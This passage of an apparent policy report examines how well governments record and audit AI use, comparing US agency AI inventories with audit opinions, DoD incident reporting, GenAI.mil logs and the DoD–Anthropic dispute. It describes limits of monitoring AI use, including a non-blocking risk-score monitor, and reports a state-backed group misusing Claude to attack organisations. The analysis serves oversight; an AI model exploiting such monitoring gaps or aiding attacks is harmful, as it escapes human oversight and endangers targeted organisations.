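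A search for AI can also start from purchasing records instead of agency offices. The Palantir pilot was in federal contracting records all along. A reviewer could take a sample of AI purchases and check whether each one appears in the buyer's inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* reviewed 13 AI purchases at DoD and other agencies, but with a different aim. It found that DoD and three other agencies had no policy requiring staff to record the lessons they learned from buying AI, and the agencies agreed to change that.

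For civilian agencies, a journalist or researcher could do much of this with public contract records and inventories. At DoD, someone with a right of access, such as GAO or the department's inspector general, would have to do it.

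## Whether agencies with clean books keep better AI records

If trouble with accounts predicts trouble with AI records, agencies with clean audit opinions should keep better AI inventories than those without. DoD alone can't test this, because it has never had a clean opinion and does not publish an inventory. But in its 2023 review, GAO judged five of 20 civilian inventories comprehensive, and independent auditors examine those agencies' accounts every year, so the two sets of results can be compared. The audit results appear in the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Management*, a chapter of the government's annual financial report.

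### Twenty inventories and the audits of the same agencies

The table uses audit results for fiscal 2022, the year the inventories covered. It includes material weaknesses because an agency can receive a clean opinion despite poor financial controls. In the last column, "data gaps" means missing or inaccurate information, and "research" means research projects that the rules required agencies to leave out.

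| Agency | Audit opinion, fiscal 2022 | Material weaknesses | What GAO found in the AI inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Disclaimer | 1 | Comprehensive |
| Justice | Clean | 1 | Comprehensive |
| National Science Foundation | Clean | 0 | Comprehensive |
| Office of Personnel Management | Clean | 1 | Comprehensive |
| Social Security Administration | Clean | 0 | Comprehensive |
| Agriculture | Clean | 2 | Data gaps |
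| Commerce | Clean | 0 | Data gaps, research, duplicates |
| Energy | Clean | 0 | Data gaps, duplicates |
| Health and Human Services | Clean, except on social insurance | 0 | Data gaps, research |
| Homeland Security | Clean | 4 | Data gaps, research, systems that were not AI |
| Interior | Clean | 1 | Data gaps, research |
| Labor | Qualified | 1 | Data gaps |
| State | Clean | 0 | Data gaps, research, systems that were not AI |
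| Transportation | Clean | 0 | Data gaps |
| Treasury | Clean | 0 | Data gaps |
| Veterans Affairs | Clean | 3 | Data gaps |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Clean | 0 | Data gaps, research |
| General Services Administration | Clean | 1 | Data gaps, research |
| NASA | Clean | 0 | Data gaps, research, duplicates |
| Agency for International Development | Clean | 0 | Data gaps, research, duplicates |
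| Housing and Urban Development | Clean | 1 | No inventory |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Clean | 0 | No inventory (exempt) |
| Small Business Administration | Disclaimer | 6 | No inventory |

Of the 20 agencies with inventories, 18 had clean audit opinions, and four of those 18 had comprehensive inventories. Of the other two, Education had a comprehensive inventory and Labor did not. If anything, the agencies with clean opinions did worse. The result barely changes with the fiscal 2023 opinions, when Agriculture went from a clean opinion to a qualified one, according to the U.S. Treasury.

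Two agencies are far too few for a comparison, however. If audit results had nothing to do with AI records, and the five comprehensive inventories were spread at random among the 20 agencies, there would be a 55 per cent chance that Education and Labor both had flawed inventories. Even that result, the most favourable to the argument, would have been little evidence for it, and the actual result is hardly evidence against it.

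Material weaknesses divide the agencies more evenly and may be the better measure, since they reflect problems with an agency's routines, and an inventory depends on routines. Three of the nine agencies with at least one weakness had comprehensive inventories, compared with two of the 11 without any. This is again the opposite of what the argument predicts, but the two rates would have been nearly equal if one of the three had left a single field blank.

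GAO's test was also a limited measure of record-keeping. GAO checked entries electronically for obvious errors, compared them with the official template and questioned officials. The test covered only the uses agencies had listed, and NASA, with 390 entries, had many more chances to fail than an agency with a handful.

The Education Department's audit trouble may have had little to do with the skills needed to keep an AI inventory. In fiscal 2023, its auditor could not give an opinion because of unresolved errors in the data used to estimate the cost of its student loans. A department can struggle with that estimate and still fill in every inventory field for each of its AI uses.

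The Small Business Administration best fits the argument that agencies with clean books keep better AI records. Its auditor issued a disclaimer of opinion and reported six material weaknesses, and the agency had no AI inventory. When it later published one, its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a fraud-detection pilot. But the Department of Housing and Urban Development also had no inventory, and it received a clean audit opinion that year.

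A similar review now would be a better test, because fewer agencies pass their audits. In fiscal 2025, six civilian agencies lacked clean opinions, according to the U.S. Treasury, and Labor's result was still pending. Auditors gave Agriculture and Energy qualified opinions. They disclaimed an opinion on Housing and Urban Development, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Agency for International Development and the Small Business Administration.

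### Homeland Security's accounts and its AI list

The Department of Homeland Security began work in 2003 and received its first clean opinion on all its financial statements for fiscal 2013, according to Khan. Its fiscal 2025 opinion was also clean, although auditors reported five material weaknesses. Like the Marine Corps, it reports accurate figures without having fixed all its internal controls.

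Its AI inventory did much worse. In February 2024 GAO examined the two cybersecurity entries on the list, and officials said one was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them, but did not confirm that each system was AI. The other entry was a tool that detects personal information so that staff do not share it unnecessarily. GAO assessed it against 11 practices for accountable AI and found that the department had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. The department had not documented the source of the data used to develop the tool or checked whether the data were reliable.

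Homeland Security agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has closed them all, citing steps the department took between September 2024 and January 2025. Under new guidance, a manager in each part of the department is responsible for the accuracy of its entries in the AI inventory and must consult people who know the system. A department-wide lead then reviews the inventory. GAO closed the recommendation on accuracy because of a written procedure, as it did with DoD's roadmap for an inventory.

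The inventories improved unevenly. GAO found that the 2023 inventory still had gaps. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that the 2024 version left three questions unanswered in 90 per cent of cases: whether a system could cause harm, how the department dealt with disparities between groups, and whether people could appeal. In February 2026 GAO found that the latest inventory contained the required information.

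The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory listed 238 AI uses, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). One new entry was Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. FedScoop noted that agents had used it since May 2025 and that journalists had reported on it before the department listed it. An annual inventory can be published on schedule and still list a tool eight months after its first use.

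FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found more serious problems by comparing the department's revised July 2026 list with the January version. In January, the department listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July list gave its start date as June 2025. The January list also described a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. These errors matter because agencies have to answer all the safeguard questions only for high-impact systems in full operation.

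Some changes went the other way. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved its licence plate tool back to pilot status, though the department gave September 2025 as the date the tool became operational. It also cleared the fields on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased its safeguards entries. An entry for a tool that helps staff answer travellers' questions disappeared without explanation.

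Some of these changes may be honest corrections. The department explained one downgrade, for a visa database, and raised one airport screening tool to high-impact. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, credited the department with revisiting the inventory at all, but complained that when a system's rating falls, "the file gets thinner".

Similar unexplained changes to DoD's financial books are one of its material weaknesses. Homeland Security's clean opinion shows that it can support its financial figures when auditors test them every year, but its AI list has had only occasional outside checks. Journalists could find the changes to the list only because Homeland Security had published the earlier version, and DoD does not have to publish such a list.

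### The British and Dutch registers

Comparing whole countries is harder, because a country's accounts can fail for reasons unrelated to the offices using AI. The UK's Whole of Government Accounts combine the accounts of more than 10,000 public bodies. In June 2026 the head of the National Audit Office (NAO) disclaimed an opinion on them because of backlogs in the accounts and audits of English local authorities (NAO, *Whole of Government Accounts 2024-25*, 2026). It was the third disclaimer in a row. The NAO counted 280 submissions from local authorities that were unaudited or had a disclaimer of their own. *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts* (Dunton, 2026) reported that only 5 per cent of the authorities had submitted audited accounts on time.

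The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool in scope, but only encourages councils and other public bodies to do so. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 26 records from central departments and their agencies, and ten from devolved and local government. One of the records covers an algorithm that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit.

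The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records of all the in-scope tools that departments had identified as of March that year. According to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, it did so, and the register had 125 records. Tesseract Academy's unofficial tally, the *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*, has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

Departments may have kept the promise in full and still left out many tools, because it covered only tools they had identified themselves and excluded the public bodies attached to them. The rules also allow exemptions, for example where a record might prejudice law enforcement. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials evaluated the records in March 2026, but they were studying public understanding and trust. Without an independent count of departments' tools, nobody can tell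 whether the 125 records cover most of the tools or a small share.

The Netherlands has something closer to an independent count. In 2024 its national auditor asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI systems they used, were trying out or had tried in the previous five years. They reported 433 (Netherlands Court of Audit, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). The auditor found 22 of them, or 5 per cent, in the public Algorithm Register (full report, Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 2024).

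This is like an auditor checking whether the trucks in the yard are on the list, but the 5 per cent is not a compliance rate, because the rules did not require organisations to register every system. Of the 433 systems, 167 were still experiments and 141 had ended. Only 120 were in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have held fewer than one in five of them.

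The auditor's count was probably too low. The auditor relied on what organisations reported, without checking whether the answers were correct or complete, and excluded military systems and officials' personal use of AI. A few organisations were not sure whether they were using systems that EU law was about to prohibit. For 54 per cent of the systems, organisations could not show that they had assessed the risks.

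The register had grown to 675 entries by 1 January 2025, according to a government letter that year to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But it also includes algorithms that are not AI, so the increase does not show how many of the 433 systems are now on it. The police had reported using 23 AI systems, but another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025) listed only six police entries. Ministries promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. In August of that year the cabinet conceded that progress was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

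The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Ministers reporting few results* (2025) found serious management problems at three ministries: Justice and Security, Defence, and Foreign Affairs. The police entries are consistent with a link between poor management and poor AI records, since the letter that counted them came from the justice and asylum ministries. So is the Ministry of Defence's record. It began to inventory its algorithms in late 2023 and reported that some of its units had yet to finish listing high-risk systems. But the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which was not one of the three, was also behind. It had registered 21 algorithms and aimed to update its entries by March 2026.

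Australia is a simpler counterexample. Its national auditor, the ANAO, gave the government's consolidated accounts for 2024–25 a clean opinion in November 2025. Three months later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described research showing that many agencies' AI statements were hard to find or uninformative, a year after the statements became mandatory.

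### What else could explain poor AI records

A clean audit opinion does not guarantee good AI records. Fourteen US agencies had clean opinions but produced flawed AI inventories. Homeland Security's inventory had serious errors 13 years after the first fiscal year for which all its accounts passed audit.

It is still unclear whether an agency needs a clean audit opinion to keep good AI records. Education is the only direct counterexample, and the test it passed measured how well it had filled in a form. Nobody has shown that any agency, with or without a clean opinion, has a complete AI list. DoD's audit failures may still affect its AI records through specific problems, such as weak control over logins, that a comparison of audit opinions is too crude to detect.

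The early inventories were surely poor partly because they were new. The instructions for the first round came out in October 2021, whereas most large agencies have prepared audited accounts since the 1990s. Homeland Security took a decade to get its accounts right, so a few years of poor AI lists are unsurprising. But practice alone did not prevent the errors in its January 2026 list.

Unclear definitions explain more of the faults GAO found. Nine agencies listed 277 research projects that the rules excluded, more than a fifth of all 1,241 entries. State Department officials said they included theirs because they expected them to go into use. Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a system's stage of development, and its officials said none of the options on the form fit. Agencies have an interest in blaming the form, but an office that misreads an instruction does not necessarily keep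 poor records.

Penalties are weak too. Homeland Security filled in many of its missing safeguards only in July, months after OMB's April deadline for switching off noncompliant high-impact AI. Quinn Anex-Ries, another analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened to those systems between April and July. The Dutch auditor noticed a related incentive, since organisations rate their own systems and a low rating spares them the stricter requirements.

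Weak penalties could also link bad accounts to bad AI records. DoD has failed every full audit since the first, for fiscal 2018, yet the president has asked Congress to raise its budget sharply. An organisation that faces little penalty for unsupported accounts may expect little penalty for an incomplete AI list. Its failed audits would then be a useful warning about its AI records, even if its accounting problems did not cause the errors in its AI list.

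## What existing incident-reporting systems miss

An agency that expects little penalty for an incomplete AI list has even less reason to report AI failures, because each report is evidence against it. No public rule yet requires agencies to report AI incidents, so nobody can measure how well they comply. But DoD has had to report hacking, lost property and aircraft accidents for years, and outsiders have tested some of those records.

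### Cyber incidents

DoD defines a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks that harms or could harm an information system or the information in it. Twenty-four organisations within the department, called cybersecurity service providers, monitor its networks. Under a 2012 manual, they are to enter every incident in a central database within 6 to 24 hours of discovery and record 46 facts about each.

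GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) examined the 12,077 incidents that Defense Department cybersecurity providers entered in a database from 2015 to 2021. For 91 per cent of them, the database had no discovery date, so it could not show whether they were reported on time. For 68 per cent, it did not show how the attacker got in. GAO also estimated from a sample that providers had no evidence of telling the right leaders about 47 per cent of the incidents, though they may have told them about some without recording it.

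The database was partly at fault because it required only 13 of the 46 facts. The other fields were optional or did not exist. Two providers that together entered 69 per cent of all incidents did so only after resolving them. Nobody was in charge of correcting these problems. Officials at Cyber Command and at the agency that runs DoD's networks said they were not responsible for ensuring that entries were complete. The headquarters that directs the defence of those networks said it had neither the staff nor the authority to check them, and did not use the database to manage incidents.

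Since 2017, a separate order has required a special report on any critical incident so that commanders hear of it quickly. At eight providers, GAO found 30 intrusions or denials of service that the providers had marked as possible enemy or anomalous activity, and 29 of them had no special report. The manual was five years older than the order and did not explain when to write one. GAO could count the missing reports only because the incidents were in the database, so it would have missed any incident that a provider had recorded in neither place.

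Defence contractors must report within 72 hours of discovering an incident that affects sensitive defence information or their ability to do critical work. They sent more than 1,500 reports from 2015 to 2021, and GAO estimated that 51 per cent arrived more than four days after discovery and 20 per cent more than 20 days after. In 55 per cent, the company did not know whether the attack had succeeded. The officials who received the reports reasonably thought it unrealistic to expect all the facts within three days, but companies sent follow-up reports in only about 11 per cent of cases.

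DoD has since carried out four of GAO's six recommendations. One was about leaks of personal data, where staff had often notified the people affected orally or by email without keeping a record. DoD now has a system that stores a copy of each notice. GAO closed another, on late and incomplete contractor reports, after DoD began briefing companies and offering them free security services. GAO's closing note has no figures on whether the reports now arrive sooner. The two unfinished recommendations are to give the department a view of all its incidents and to write procedures for the critical ones. DoD had expected to finish both in June 2025.

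### Lost F-35 parts

The people holding the pool of F-35 spare parts that DoD left out of its accounts have also disagreed about whether they must report losses. DoD policy requires a prompt investigation of each loss to decide who is liable. Contractors are supposed to use an online system to report losses of property the government provides for their work, known as government-furnished property.

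According to GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023), one of the programme's two main contractors recorded more than a million parts as lost, damaged or destroyed between May 2018 and October 2022. It valued them at over $85 million. The contractor had submitted about 60,000 of these losses, or 6 per cent, to the office that runs the programme, and the office had reviewed less than 2 per cent of the total. The 940,000 not submitted included 34 actuator doors worth more than $3.2 million. The true total may be higher, because the office had no record of its own to compare with the contractor's.

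The contractor argued that once the government had accepted the parts, they were no longer government-furnished property unless a contract change made them so again. It therefore recorded the losses in its own spreadsheets and told the office about them from time to time. The other main contractor considered its parts government-furnished and entered every loss in the online system, with a plan to prevent a repeat. DoD's contract inspectors were also split on the question. Those who agreed with the first contractor left most of the parts out of their reviews of how well it managed government property.

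In March 2023 DoD sent the contractor a contract change that would have settled the question, and the contractor rejected it 13 days later. In July 2025 all four of GAO's recommendations were still open, and GAO was waiting for an update from DoD. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reported that the programme's counts up to the end of fiscal 2025 had covered only equipment worth over $1 million. The lost doors cost about $95,000 each, so a count with that threshold would not have found them missing.

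A rule on AI incidents could fail for the same reason. If one office counts a chatbot's wrong answer as an incident and another considers it an ordinary error, only the first will report it, even though both are following the rule as they understand it.

### Accidents that are hard to hide

Reporting probably works best for serious aircraft accidents. The services class a mishap as "Class A" if it kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. Leavitt (2018) told Congress that navy units had to telephone the safety centre within an hour of a Class A mishap and enter it in the reporting system within four hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* counted 54 Class A mishaps across the military in fiscal 2024 and 39 in fiscal 2025.

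Those counts are believable mainly because a crash leaves many traces besides the report. An aircraft on a property list is missing, the dead have families, and a $2.5 million repair needs a budget. Nobody appears to have published a test of how many Class A mishaps go unreported, but a commander who tried to hide one would need many people to keep quiet.

The details are less reliable than the counts. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) found more than 6,000 non-combat mishaps of all classes from 2013 to 2018, but no consistent way of reporting them across the services. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) looked at 35 facts that the services had agreed to report for each mishap. Depending on the service, safety centres failed to collect 10 to 17 of them in a standard form.

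Organizations can also fail to share good reports. In December 2025, GAO found that the people responsible for the Osprey, which several services fly, had not proactively shared hazard and accident reports with one another. The same month, Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025) reported that Congress was demanding summaries of nearly three years of internal investigations.

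Smaller accidents are much easier to miss. Naval Safety Command's *Tackling Naval Enterprise Underreporting* compared the 508 fires in an August 2022 briefing about the navy's ship maintenance centres with the 203 in the central safety system. Some ships had poor connections to the safety system, and the maintenance centres did not report consistently. The command also cites research on civilian workplaces, where people did not report injuries because they feared reprisals, thought an injury was minor or weren't sure that work had caused it.

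The command rates naval aviation and the navy's crane operations as excellent at reporting hazards but gives no figures. It also thinks the navy gets more reports of serious mishaps because it can offer "safety privilege", which limits the use of what witnesses tell safety investigators.

Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but caused little or none, are harder still to collect. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation CNA, consulted experts on six systems that the services run for reporting near misses, including separate ones for bird strikes, faulty parachute drops and cranes. An AI near miss would leave even less evidence than one with a crane. If a military doctor corrects a wrong dose in AI-drafted notes before anyone acts on it, her memory may be the only record of the error.

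### Why a missing report is harder to find than a missing payment

When DoD pays a supplier, the supplier has an invoice and the Treasury records the payment. An auditor who doubts DoD's list of payments can search those records for payments missing from it. This is slow, as the department's trouble with its Treasury balance shows, but the records exist because the supplier and the Treasury need them. Nothing obliges a second party to keep a matching record of an AI incident, so if a benefits office leaves a chatbot's bad advice out of its reports, no mismatch between records reveals the omission.

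The harm may also go unnoticed. A claimant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may assume that she did not qualify, and the office that rejected her sees one more refusal among thousands. Even attacks on computers can leave no usable trace. GAO found that, as of August 2023, 17 of 23 federal agencies were at the "not effective" level for logging events on their systems.

The person best placed to report an incident often caused it or works for the manager who chose the tool. A supplier has a financial reason to report an unpaid bill, but an analyst who reports that she pasted restricted documents into a public chatbot may be reprimanded.

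A low count can mean that few incidents happened or that few were reported. Suppose Agency A has 1,000 AI incidents in a year and its staff report 10 per cent of them, while Agency B has 200 and its staff report 90 per cent. A publishes 100 incidents and B publishes 180, so A looks safer although it had five times as many. An auditor who checked all 100 of A's reports might find every one accurate and still know nothing about the other 900 incidents.

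The next year A trains its staff and promises not to punish honest mistakes. Its incidents fall to 800 and the share reported rises to 30 per cent. It now publishes 240 reports, well over twice as many as before, despite having fewer incidents. If A's managers are judged on the published number, they will probably conclude that the training was a mistake. The navy saw something like this rise in reports. After the 2020 fire that wrecked the USS Bonhomme Richard, it put more people on deck to watch for fires. The maintenance briefing credited them with raising the number reported, while judging that fire prevention was making a difference.

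DoD's count of cyber incidents fell from 3,880 in 2015 to 948 in 2021. Officials credited better defences, and GAO accepted that DoD's efforts had reduced the number. They may well be right, but the count would have fallen by about the same proportion if the number of incidents had held steady and the share that providers recorded had dropped from 80 per cent to 20. The database can't be used to rule this out because it holds only the incidents that providers recorded.

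Two separate lists of the same kind of incident can help estimate how many incidents occurred, including those on neither list. For example, an agency's computer help desk might have logged 60 AI incidents and its complaints office 50, with 15 on both lists. If the two offices hear about incidents independently, the complaints list works as a sample of all incidents. The help desk caught 15 of those 50, or 30 per cent. Its 60 incidents are therefore probably about 30 per cent of all incidents, so the total is about 200. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

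The two lists together contain only 95 incidents, so the method suggests that more than half of all incidents are on neither. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but serious incidents tend to reach both offices and quiet ones tend to reach neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. It also requires knowing which incidents are on each list. The published totals for the navy's fires, 508 and 203, are not enough because they don't show how many fires appear in both.

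### AI incidents that have come to light

Most known AI incidents in the US government became public without a formal report. In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The files were not classified, and the agency said he had permission to use the tool. Automated warnings had flagged the uploads and Department of Homeland Security officials had reviewed the possible damage, so a record existed before journalists made the incident public.

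The same month, NBC News reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used an AI tool to identify recruits with police experience, who could take a shorter course. The tool had wrongly selected people whose CVs merely contained the word "officer", and some of them had gone to field offices without the full training. NBC's sources were officials, not a published report.

Sometimes it is hard to establish whether AI was involved at all. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. Other journalists found traces in the references that suggested ChatGPT had supplied some of them. The White House blamed formatting errors and issued a corrected version. Without a record of how staff had compiled the references, outsiders could not confirm whether they had used AI.

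The fullest official account came from the courts, which OMB's AI rules do not cover. Two federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors such as invented quotations. Neither publicly explained the errors until Senator Chuck Grassley asked. In letters he released in October, they acknowledged that their staff members had used AI tools in drafting the orders. The lawyers provided an outside check, as a supplier does for an auditor, because they had their own records and a reason to compare them. Most people who receive a decision that AI helped write have neither the training nor the source material to do the same.

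AI companies sometimes disclose incidents too. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations worldwide, including government agencies, and had broken into a few. The incident was an attack using AI rather than a failure in an agency's own use of it, and Anthropic did not name the targets.

Watchdogs have so far reported more on missing procedures than on particular incidents. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, although clinicians were using two chat tools with patients' information. If one of those tools had left a diagnosis out of a summary, the health service might have learned of it through its ordinary patient-safety reports,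 but nobody was responsible for recognising it as an AI problem or looking for others like it.

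## What computer logs and AI vendors can show

A computer can record every request to a chatbot whether or not the user wants it to, while an incident report exists only if somebody decides to write one. This is the best reason to think AI use might be easier to verify than spending. How much an auditor could learn from such a log would depend on what each entry contains and how much AI use happens on systems the log doesn't cover.

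### One request, step by step

Suppose a sergeant who buys equipment for an army base asks a chatbot to compare bids from three suppliers. When she signs in, the system records her account and the time. It stores the bids she uploads and the question she types, then sends them to a particular version of an AI model, perhaps with standing instructions she never sees and passages retrieved from other documents. The model ranks the second bid first. If the system works as an agent, it may then act on that answer, for instance by emailing the suppliers, and a good log will include that action too.

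| What the log can hold | A question it can settle | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Which accounts used the tool | Whether the account's owner was at the keyboard |
| Time | Whether anyone used the tool before approval or after a ban | How long the user spent checking the answer |
| Model and version | Whether the request went to an approved model | How the supplier trained that model |
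| Question and uploaded files | Whether anyone entered restricted information | What the user wanted the answer for |
| Answer, with any sources looked up | Whether the system invented a fact or gave forbidden advice | Whether anyone relied on it |
| Action by an agent | What the system changed, and who approved it | Whether the approver understood the change |

A system may keep all of this or only the account and the time, depending on how its builders set it up. With a full log, an auditor could check whether people followed many ordinary rules without interviewing anyone. For example, she could compare the accounts with training records to find untrained users, or search the uploads for personal data.

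She could not see what the sergeant did next. The contract file shows which supplier won, and the log shows which one the AI ranked first. If they match, the AI may have persuaded the sergeant, or the sergeant may have reached the same view independently. OMB's rules for high-impact AI depend on whether the output was a principal basis for a decision, which a log of requests can't show.

Written work is easier to trace. Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026). An auditor with the log could compare a finished report with the AI's drafts and measure how much of the text survived, but she still would not know whether anyone had checked the report's facts.

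### GenAI.mil

Those officials used GenAI.mil, DoD's own platform for commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, and DoD later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Because so many staff use this one platform, it is the department's best chance of getting a nearly complete record of everyday AI use.

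GenAI.mil grew quickly. By May it had 1.3 million users and had received more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). In September a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million are "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

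Even user counts, which should be the easiest figures to get from a log, are hard to compare as published. In June, DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform. Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) called the same number daily users, which seems too high. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million prompts in 38 days, but the platform took more than five months to reach that total. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", which is probably the number of people allowed to use it. DoD may well have exact figures, but outsiders can't tell what each published number measures.

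CDO Magazine lists persistent chat histories among GenAI.mil's features, so the system must store at least some of what people type. An auditor would need to know how long the system keeps the histories, whether users can delete them, and whether anyone but the user can read them.

DoD's older systems give some idea of how it monitors AI. The U.S. Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* describes automated log monitoring for an earlier Air Force chatbot, with a DoD cybersecurity provider watching for threats. This kind of monitoring is good at spotting intruders, but an officer who signs in normally and asks a forbidden question would look like any other user.

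The army has treated chatbot logs as a record-keeping issue as well as a security one. In August 2025 guidance, the U.S. Army (2025) required the owners of AI systems to capture and manage the records those systems generate, including prompts and AI-written content. It also warned that staff could use AI tools to get around records rules on a large scale. But GenAI.mil belongs to the department, so an army rule for system owners may not apply to it.

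### Reading 57 million prompts

If GenAI.mil's log is complete, an auditor could draw prompts at random, work out what each was for, and check whether that purpose is among the 378 AI use cases DoD counted. No reviewer of a DoD AI inventory has been able to check one this way, starting from actual use.

She could test rules in the same way. If she reads 300 random prompts and none breaks a rule, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all prompts break it. That would be enough for a rule about tone or formatting. But 1 per cent of 57 million prompts is 570,000, and even a handful of breaches would matter if the rule banned, say, using a chatbot to choose targets.

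To find rare breaches, an auditor has to search the whole log, which requires software that can classify prompts by subject. Suppose one in 10,000 of 57 million prompts breaks a serious rule, or 5,700 in all. A program that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would find about 5,100 real breaches and raise about 570,000 false alarms. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged prompt would need about five years of full-time work. Better software would reduce the false alarms, and the auditor could begin with the most suspicious prompts or with the offices where a breach would do most harm. Even so, a department could keep a complete and accurate log for years without knowing which breaches it recorded.

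### Uses that never reach the log

A platform's log covers only that platform. Some staff use AI through personal accounts, and what their agency can see then depends mostly on the device. Uploads to ChatGPT by the acting head of the cybersecurity agency triggered automated warnings. But if an employee photographs a document and asks a chatbot about it on her own phone, her agency gets no warning. The chatbot company has a record but may not know that she works for the government.

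An approved tool gives staff less reason to use unapproved ones, and GenAI.mil has probably reduced that use, but its log can't show by how much. If 3 million people are allowed to use the platform and 2 million do so in a given week, the other million may be using a different AI tool or none at all.

DoD usually can't get the logs from contractors' own systems. It recently faced this problem with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In March 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, DoD's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to contractors' work for DoD. To confirm that everyone has complied, DoD needs a completeness test that finds everywhere Claude was running, including inside products that contractors built on it, and it has no list to start from.

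The ban is also hard to police from then on. According to MeriTalk, it bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, but not for other customers. An engineer could lawfully ask Claude about a civilian aircraft, then break the rule by asking about a fighter. Both questions would appear in her employer's log, which DoD would have to request from the employer.

Classified networks may have excellent logs, but few people can read them. According to Scientific American, Claude became available on classified systems in late 2024 through a platform run by Palantir. An inspector with security clearance could in principle examine that platform's records, but the public would see at most the inspector's conclusions.

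When AI is used in combat, a log can record a human decision without showing how much thought went into it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported the military's assurance that humans make the final calls. Suppose a system proposes a target and an officer approves it four seconds later. The log would prove that a human made the final call, but not whether she had studied the target for an hour on another screen or had approved the last 50 proposals just as fast. A weapon may not leave even that record, since a drone that destroys itself on impact also destroys any log it has not already transmitted.

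### What Anthropic could check

A supplier's log would give an auditor a second record to compare with the agency's, but the dispute between DoD and Anthropic shows that a supplier may be able to see little.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), DoD and Anthropic began discussing in autumn 2025 whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and DoD asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every DoD contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic again refused to drop the two restrictions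 in February, and in March Hegseth excluded the company as a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. DoD argued that decisions about lawful military operations belong to the government, not a supplier. The department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

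Anthropic could not check that assurance directly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called its usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot read DoD's prompts to Claude. A monitor on the government version of the model gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not access the model or see how it was used once DoD had deployed it on classified systems.

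DoD has good reason to keep suppliers away from its data. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Pentagon security officials worried early on that commercial AI companies would store prompts and train new models on them. The data in GenAI.mil therefore stay in the government's environment. This protects secrets, but it also means there is no outside copy of the log for an auditor to check.

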